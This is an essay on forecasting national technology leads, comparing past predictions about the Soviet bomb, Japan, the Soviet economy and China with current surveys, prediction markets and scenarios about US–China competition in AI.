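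In May 1949 a committee of American officers assessed the plan for attacking 70 Soviet target areas (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*). Even assuming that every bomb would reach its target, the committee expected the attack to reduce Soviet industrial capacity by only 30–40%. It predicted that the attack could kill as many as 2.7 million people, but that the Soviet government would not surrender and most of its people would become more willing to fight. It also expected that the Soviet army could still advance quickly into Western Europe, though fuel shortages would weaken it later.

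Some people think the United States had a decisive advantage and chose not to use it. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted the country to attack before the Soviets had a bomb. In an online discussion of *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, one participant argues that the United States could probably have prevented a Soviet bomb. Others reply that much of the Soviet programme was in secret locations and that early bombers were easy to shoot down. The Harmon committee's findings support these replies for 1949, and the American stockpile had been much smaller before that. The United States had 299 bombs by the summer of 1950, but it had already lost its monopoly.

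Forecasts of a long nuclear monopoly may have given the U.S. government less reason to build bombs quickly before the monopoly ended in 1949. According to a study from the U.S. Air Force Academy, the American policy of containing the Soviet Union was at first based on the assumption that a usable Soviet bomb was about a decade away.

This history suggests that a lead in other technologies should also be measured from when the leader can use the technology on a large scale. By that standard, the American lead was much shorter than four years. Another participant in the discussion points out that software differs from bombs because copying it takes almost no time. An AI company could put a new model to work much faster than the United States could make plutonium, though it would still need chips to run the copies, and machines for anything physical. So although the atomic monopoly is good evidence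 that being first is not enough for domination, it is weak evidence that a four-year lead in AI would be harmless.

### Japan as the next leader

In *The Emerging Japanese Superstate* (1970), the American futurist Herman Kahn forecast that Japan's income per person would pass that of the United States around 1990 and that its total output would probably match America's around 2000. Japan had grown by about 10% a year in the 1960s. Kahn thought its high savings, good education and national sense of purpose would keep growth fast for decades.

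In 1970 Japan's output was about a fifth of America's. If Japan had kept growing by 10% a year and the United States by 4%, Japan would have caught up after about 29 years, close to Kahn's date. At 4% and 3%, which are closer to the actual growth rates over the next two decades, it would have taken about 167 years. When a follower overtakes the leader depends almost entirely on how long the follower's fast growth lasts.

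Japan's output reached about 73% of America's in 1995 at market exchange rates, but had fallen back below half by 2000 and is now about a seventh. Kahn's other forecast came true at market exchange rates, with Japanese income per person higher than American income from about 1987 to 2000. Adjusted for Japan's higher prices, Japanese income per person never exceeded about 85% of the American level.

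In *Japan as Number One* (1979), the Harvard sociologist Ezra Vogel argued instead that Japan had handled crime, schooling, relations between companies and workers, and other problems of a modern industrial society better than other countries, and that Americans should learn from it. The book did not forecast that Japan would have the largest economy, though many people remember it that way. Japan still has little crime and very long life expectancy, so part of Vogel's case has held up well. His praise for Japan's economic management looked much worse after share and property prices collapsed in the early 1990s.

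The strongest alarm about technology concerned computers. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that reason by applying logical rules to large stores of knowledge. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded AI companies, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States could lose its leadership in computing. The American military started a research programme that spent about a billion dollars over the following decade, more than twice the cost of the Japanese project. Britain and the European Community also started programmes.

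The Japanese researchers built working machines, but hardly anyone wanted them. Ordinary computers had become faster and cheaper in the meantime, and the ministry eventually gave the software away. Later AI succeeded mostly by learning from data, an approach the project had not chosen.

The alarm had some basis, because Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips. In 1988 Japan had about half of world semiconductor sales. An earlier project by the same ministry had helped, but its goal was to match what IBM was expected to build. The Fifth Generation project had no leader to follow, so its planners had to guess which kind of computing would matter, and they guessed wrong. By 2019 Japan's share of semiconductor sales was about a tenth.

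The usual explanation for these failed forecasts is that they extrapolated catch-up growth past the frontier. This fits the Fifth Generation project well, but Japan's economy less well. Japan's growth slowed sharply in the 1970s, when its average income was still well below America's. Its carmakers were near the frontier by then, but its farms and shops were not. The financial crash and a shrinking workforce also contributed a lot to the stagnation of the 1990s. Ding's explanation, that American businesses used computers more widely, accounts for some of America's success but not for Japan's crash.

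### Soviet growth and China's rise

Paul Samuelson's *Economics*, the leading American textbook of its day, made a similar forecast about the Soviet Union. The 1961 edition put Soviet output at about half the American level and suggested that it might overtake American output between 1984 and 1997. The 1980 edition changed those dates to 2002 and 2012, so the earliest date was still 22 years away, compared with 23 in 1961.

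By Maddison's estimates, Soviet output rose from 35% of America's in 1950 to 43% in 1973, then fell to 34% in 1990, the year before the country broke up. The Soviet government had grown the economy quickly by moving farm workers into factories and investing a very large share of output. It could not keep moving workers off farms forever, and the heavy investment brought smaller and smaller returns. Outsiders also found Soviet output hard to measure because planners set the prices, so Samuelson may have started from too high a figure.

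Forecasters have also underestimated rising countries. In 2003 two economists at Goldman Sachs, Dominic Wilson and Roopa Purushothaman, projected that China's economy would pass Japan's by about 2015 and America's by about 2040. Many people thought this was bold, but China passed Japan in 2010. Wilson and Purushothaman had assumed that China's growth would slow, which is sensible in general, but they expected the slowdown too soon. The 2040 date may still prove too early, since China's output fell relative to America's, from about 75% in 2021 to about 64% in 2024 at market exchange rates.

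In "Why China Can't Innovate", a 2014 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, Regina Abrami, William Kirby and Warren McFarlan argued that political control of universities and companies would hold back Chinese invention. Within ten years, two Chinese companies were making more than half of the world's batteries for electric cars, and China led in breakthrough papers in several fields. The argument was too pessimistic as a general forecast, but it could be right about some kinds of invention, since American companies have still built the best AI models.

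### Errors that recur

Several forecasters, including Kahn and Samuelson, assumed that a country's recent growth would continue after the conditions behind it had changed. The CIA and Groves made nearly the opposite mistake. They gave too much weight to a fixed obstacle and too little to what a determined government could do about it. Abrami, Kirby and McFarlan may have done the same with China's political system. So a rule such as "ignore alarms about rising countries" would have worked for Japan but not for the Soviet bomb.

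Gordin notes that people who said "five years" in 1945 often said it again in 1947 and 1949. Vague wording made it easier to move the date, because "having the bomb" could mean a working reactor, a test or an arsenal. The measured lag can also depend on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* cites a CIA history that puts the first Soviet hydrogen bomb nine months after the American one. Ord points out that this Soviet bomb got most of its power from fission, and that the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb came in 1955, which makes the lag about three years.

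A forecast can also change its own outcome. The American government supported its chip industry in the 1980s partly out of fear of Japan. If that support worked, some of the alarms were reasonable warnings about what would have happened without it.

These cases are a poor basis for judging forecasts in general, because they were chosen for being famous, and forecasts usually become famous by being badly wrong. A correct forecast in 1975 that the United States would still lead in computing in 1985 would have drawn little attention. The cases also overlap, since all the estimates of the Soviet bomb were about a single outcome, and most of the forecasts about Japan were in effect about another.

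### How to build a fair sample

Researchers could choose the sources before looking at any outcomes. They could use, for example, every declassified intelligence estimate and every issue of a few newspapers and economics journals from 1945 to 2015. The researchers would collect every forecast that named a country, something measurable and a date, including forecasts that the leader would stay ahead. People who did not know the outcomes would decide what each forecast meant, including which exchange rate to use, so that nobody could pick a rate because it made Kahn's forecast look right.

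When a forecaster gave a probability, the researchers could use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If an event did not happen, a forecast of 80% would score 0.64 and a forecast of 50% would score 0.25. The researchers should also score two simple rules on the same questions, one predicting that the current leader stays ahead and the other that recent trends continue. Experts who could not beat both rules would deserve little more trust than the rules themselves.

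The researchers would also have to group forecasts that depend on the same events. If 150 of 200 forecasts were about Japan in the 1980s, the sample would contain far fewer than 200 independent tests. There may be only a few dozen separate episodes since 1945, enough to detect a large bias but probably not to show which kind of forecaster does best.

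## What forecasters and experts expect of AI

Most forecasts about which country will lead in AI concern the 2030s or later, so nobody can score them yet. They come from surveys, forecasting websites and organisations with an interest in the answer. Many address a slightly different question from whether one country will pull far ahead of the others.

### Two or three developers, or dozens?

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts between 30 April and 16 June 2026 about AI in 2035. Respondents moved a slider towards 0 if they thought only two or three actors would be able to build frontier AI, and towards 100 if they thought dozens would. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power by 2035* (Brandt and Segal, 2026) reports 362 responses, with 46% expecting two or three actors and 54% expecting dozens.

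Those percentages seem to count everyone on each half of the scale, so someone who chose 45 would count as expecting two or three actors. This makes little difference, because only 10% chose a number between 40 and 60. Most answers were near one end or the other, so the average would be an opinion that few respondents held.

Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may disagree about whether AI will keep improving as developers use more compute, or about what counts as diffusion. By 2035, dozens of countries might be able to build any AI system that exists today, while only two companies could build the best systems of 2035. Some respondents may have called that diffusion, and others concentration.

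The survey also asked which events would change the outcome.

| Event | Expected effect | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| A government takes over a leading AI company | Concentration | over 60% |
| A serious AI accident | Concentration | over 60% |
| Conflict between the US and China | Concentration | 53% |
| A binding international treaty | Concentration | 43% |
| A major open release of a frontier model | Diffusion | over 65% |
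| Developing countries pool their compute | Diffusion | over 65% |

Brandt and Segal were surprised that so many people expected a treaty to concentrate AI. They suggest that respondents were thinking of nuclear arms control, which tries to limit how many countries have the weapons.

Younger respondents were more likely to expect concentration. The share was 61% among those aged 35 to 49, 53% among those aged 50 to 64 and 32% among those aged 65 or over. The oldest group was the largest. Among the other respondents, about 57% expected concentration, so the small overall majority for diffusion depends on the age mix of the people who answered.

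The council invited its own members and those of a network of similar institutes abroad to take the survey. Of the respondents who gave their details, 84% lived in North America and 3% in East Asia, and 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science. The results therefore reflect the views of American foreign policy experts much better than those of Chinese engineers.

The survey question was about the number of actors, not whether one country would lead. Two actors could be the United States and China, or two companies in San Francisco. *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) shows that concentration is much higher by country than by developer. It uses an index that sums the squares of the percentage shares, which gives 10,000 if one producer makes everything and 5,000 if two make half each. For frontier models, the index was about 490 by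 developer in 2025, equivalent to about 20 developers with equal shares, but about 5,500 by country in 2026.

### Surveys that ask about countries

In November and December 2025 the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, asked 447 experts from 72 countries about the world in 2036. Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) report in *Welcome to 2036* that 47% expected the United States to lead in technological innovation and 44% expected China to. For economic power, 58% chose China and 33% chose the United States. Only 7% thought the United States would be the world's dominant power, and 4% thought China would. About nine in ten expected the two to compete, either as heads of rival blocs or alongside other powers.

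The share of people who choose a country is not the probability that it will lead. If everyone thought the United States had a 55% chance, all of them would choose it. According to a comment published with the results, the majority is also probably wrong about the economy. If 2025 growth rates continued, China's output would not pass America's until 2041 at market exchange rates. Such projections are unreliable, as Japan's history shows, but this one is at least based on recent growth.

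*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked the narrower question of where people would mainly produce digital minds (computer systems with conscious experiences) ten years after the first one. The median answers were 40% for the United States, 30% for China and 10% for Europe. Of the 57 people who answered, 34 rated the United States higher than China and 15 rated China higher. The question counted only the place where a system first became a digital mind, so it left out the supply chain.

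### What forecasting websites ask

Metaculus is a website where people compete to make accurate forecasts. In 2025, 61 people had answered its question *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025). They gave Google's parent company, Alphabet, a 34.6% chance, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. By October 2026, 98 people had answered.

These forecasters gave the three American companies a combined chance of 74%, so they apparently expected the United States to be first. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so knowing which company was first might not be enough to identify the country. On a related question, Metaculus forecasters gave an 11% chance that the first AGI would come from a government project. A private company would be more likely than a government to sell its AI abroad, which would help other countries keep up.

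Metaculus forecasters also expect much slower growth than most models of a runaway leader assume. Their median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year, though only 35 people have answered. At that rate, output doubles about every ten years, and a seven-month lag would leave the follower's economy only about 4% smaller than the leader's.

The forecaster Matthew Barnett asked *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?* on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. In December 2025, traders put the chance at 39% for the United States, 22% for China, 6% for Singapore, and 5% each for Britain and India. Only 25 people had traded, so one confident trader could have moved these numbers a lot.

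Under the rules, the winner is the first country, or group such as the European Union, that in Barnett's opinion has grown at an annualised rate of more than 30% for at least one quarter because of AI. That requires output to rise by only about 7% in three months, which is easier for small economies than for large ones. Ireland's output rose by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved patents and other assets there. Singapore could win in a similar way by hosting enough AI business, even if it invented none of the technology and fell behind in the next quarter.

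Another market, Manifold's *Will China or the US announce ‘AGI’ first?*, stood at 60% with three traders. It resolves as "yes" if either country announces AGI by the end of 2030, so the 60% doesn't show which country traders expect to be first.

State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese company's model will outrank the best American models on a major leaderboard. Kimi K3 topped one ranking while it was still months behind on other tests, so a forecaster could judge the prediction right or wrong depending on which leaderboard they chose.

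The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests). Three of its reports, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), include no question about which country will lead or how large its share will be. The panel's survey on security and geopolitics may include more relevant questions.

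### A second Great Divergence?

In January 2026 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a paper on whether AI could repeat the Great Divergence between the West and the rest of the world. The paper is not a neutral source, because the council works for President Trump, whose policy is American dominance in AI, and the paper ends by praising that policy.

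The United States ranks first on most measures of AI investment, performance and compute. The paper argues that if AI changes the economy as much as industrialisation did, the leading countries may again pull ahead of the rest, but it gives no probability.

The paper collects estimates of how much AI could raise GDP, mostly over about ten years. They range from about 1% to 45%, and Goldman Sachs estimates 7%. By comparison, the West's income rose about 3.8-fold relative to the rest of the world's between 1820 and 2000, or about 8% a decade. If the United States alone gained Goldman Sachs's 7%, its income would rise relative to other countries' at roughly that historical pace, but for only one decade. Even if one country alone gained 45% every decade, it would take more than three decades to match the original divergence. AGI might have a much larger effect, but the paper mostly leaves it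 out.

The paper's own figures are the best evidence against a one-sided gain. Seven countries had models among the world's top 200, and the furthest behind, Israel, trailed the United States by only 11 months. Americans accounted for 19% of ChatGPT's traffic. Middle-income countries accounted for half of all generative AI use in 2024, and low-income countries for less than 1%. On these figures, AI seems more likely to widen the gap between the poorest countries and everyone else than the gap between the United States and other rich countries.

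### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two ways the competition between the United States and China could go. Anthropic recommends policies that would hold back Chinese developers. It has a stated concern about authoritarian governments, but also a commercial interest, because it competes with those developers.

In the scenario Anthropic prefers, the United States stops chip smuggling, keeps Chinese companies out of foreign data centres and acts against distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the lead is growing. In the other scenario, the United States does not act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China still gains, because it uses AI more widely in its economy and army and sells cheap AI systems abroad.

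Anthropic argues that Chinese companies have excellent researchers but too little compute, and have kept up only by using American chips and models. More compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. As AI does more of the research, a lead in compute would become a growing lead in capability. This feedback resembles the self-reinforcing technology in Sytsma's simulations.

The low end of Anthropic's range is plausible, since the Institute for Progress estimated that America's compute advantage alone should give it a lead of about 13 months. A lead of 24 months would require much more. Anthropic pairs strict policy with a large lead and lax policy with a small one, but a forecaster would also need to consider other combinations, such as strict controls that fail to slow China.

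Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after a large AI conference in Shanghai, makes the strongest case for that combination. It accepts that the controls impose real costs and that Chinese companies have not fully evaded them at the frontier, but argues that China has now organised its industry around them, so tightening them further would achieve less. JPMorganChase, a bank with clients in both countries, also describes China as betting on wide adoption more than on the best model. If that bet is right, even a 24-month lead in models might not give the United States a comparable economic lead.

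In June 2026, a month after Anthropic's essay, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that a new Chinese model, GLM-5.2, could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks by itself. This is consistent with Anthropic's expectation that the gap would stay small while the loopholes remained open. The United States has now restricted the renting of chips abroad, which will allow a better test. If the gap has not grown by 2028 despite that rule and better defences against distillation, Anthropic will probably have overestimated what such policies can do.

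### The argument that America would win on compute

In *AI 2027*, by the non-profit AI Futures Project, China remains three to six months behind America through 2028. Many readers thought this underestimated China, and the group argued in defense of its own work that America would stay ahead. The group says it would prefer an international agreement to a race.

The group estimated that the United States had about five times as much AI compute as China. It thinks the amount of compute in a single project matters most, so it expects a shorter American lead than the national totals might suggest. It imagined China putting 10% of the world's compute into one national project while the leading American company had 15–20%, which is only 1.5 to 2 times as much.

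The group also argued that China could not make up for this with more researchers. In its model of AI research, a thousandfold increase in researchers, all as good as the best humans, makes progress only 25 times faster because experiments need compute. It concluded that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would hardly matter.

Its own numbers suggest otherwise. If each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, and a thousandfold increase speeds it up 25-fold, then each doubling adds about 38%. Quadrupling the number of researchers would then make progress about 1.9 times as fast, similar to the effect the group expects from America's compute. The true figure could be lower, because the AI researchers in the model are better as well as more numerous. It could also be higher, because a shortage of compute should matter less with few researchers than with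 a thousand times as many.

The group concedes that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came in the 2030s, after China had learned to make its own advanced chips. Better enforcement of export controls might delay this until the late 2030s. Metaculus forecasters expect the first general AI system in November 2030. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gives 2050 as the year by which most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, assuming they agree before 2100. Both forecasts make the group's window of 2027–28 look early, though neither is about an intelligence explosion.

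The panel may be underestimating how fast AI will improve. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

A war over Taiwan could undermine the arguments of both the AI Futures Project and Anthropic, since the American lead in compute depends on chips from TSMC. In the Atlantic Council survey, 70% of respondents expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years.

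### Splitting the question into parts

Forecasters often do better with several specific questions than with one vague one. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) describes how Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology divided three scenarios for the AI industry and US–China relations into measurable predictors, such as the level of trade between the two countries. About 1,000 volunteers then forecast these predictors.

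A forecaster could do the same for the question of whether the United States will produce more than half of the world's output ten years after the first AGI. They would ask which country develops AGI first, how long its lead is, whether it blocks the technology from spreading, and whether other countries follow too slowly to keep its share of output from passing half.

The numbers below are invented to show the method. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of being first. If it is first, it has a 25% chance of leading by at least a year. The chance that it blocks diffusion is 50% with a lead that long and 30% with a shorter one.

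| American lead | Blocks diffusion? | Chance of this case | Chance that others follow too slowly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year or more | Yes | 10% | 30% | 3.0% |
| A year or more | No | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Less than a year | Yes | 18% | 10% | 1.8% |
| Less than a year | No | 42% | 1% | 0.4% |

The results add up to about 5.7%. Raising the chance that the United States is first from 80% to 90% would increase the total only to 6.4%. A forecaster who expects a very fast intelligence explosion might instead put the four chances that others follow too slowly at 60%, 20%, 50% and 10%, which would raise the total to about 21%. Questions on forecasting websites are mostly about who will be first, but the largest disagreements are about what happens afterwards.

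When a forecast multiplies the probabilities of several steps, each probability must assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose three events must all happen, and each has a 60% chance if AI progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. If fast and slow progress are equally likely, the chance of all three is 11.2%, the average of 21.6% under fast progress and 0.8% under slow progress. Each event has a 40% chance overall, but multiplying those three chances gives 6.4%, which is too low because fast progress makes all three events more likely.

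A probability of this kind also doesn't show what a policy would achieve. A government might block diffusion mainly when it already had a long lead, so a high chance of success after blocking could be due to the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on ordinary questions. When researchers tested them on conditional questions about a year ago, they did much worse, so it is unclear whether they could fill in this table well.

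Sentinel, a forecasting group, gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would match the level of Anthropic's Fable by March 2027. It defined that level as a score of 160 on Epoch AI's index. The United States has already shown that it is willing to try to block the spread of AI. In June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most capable models.
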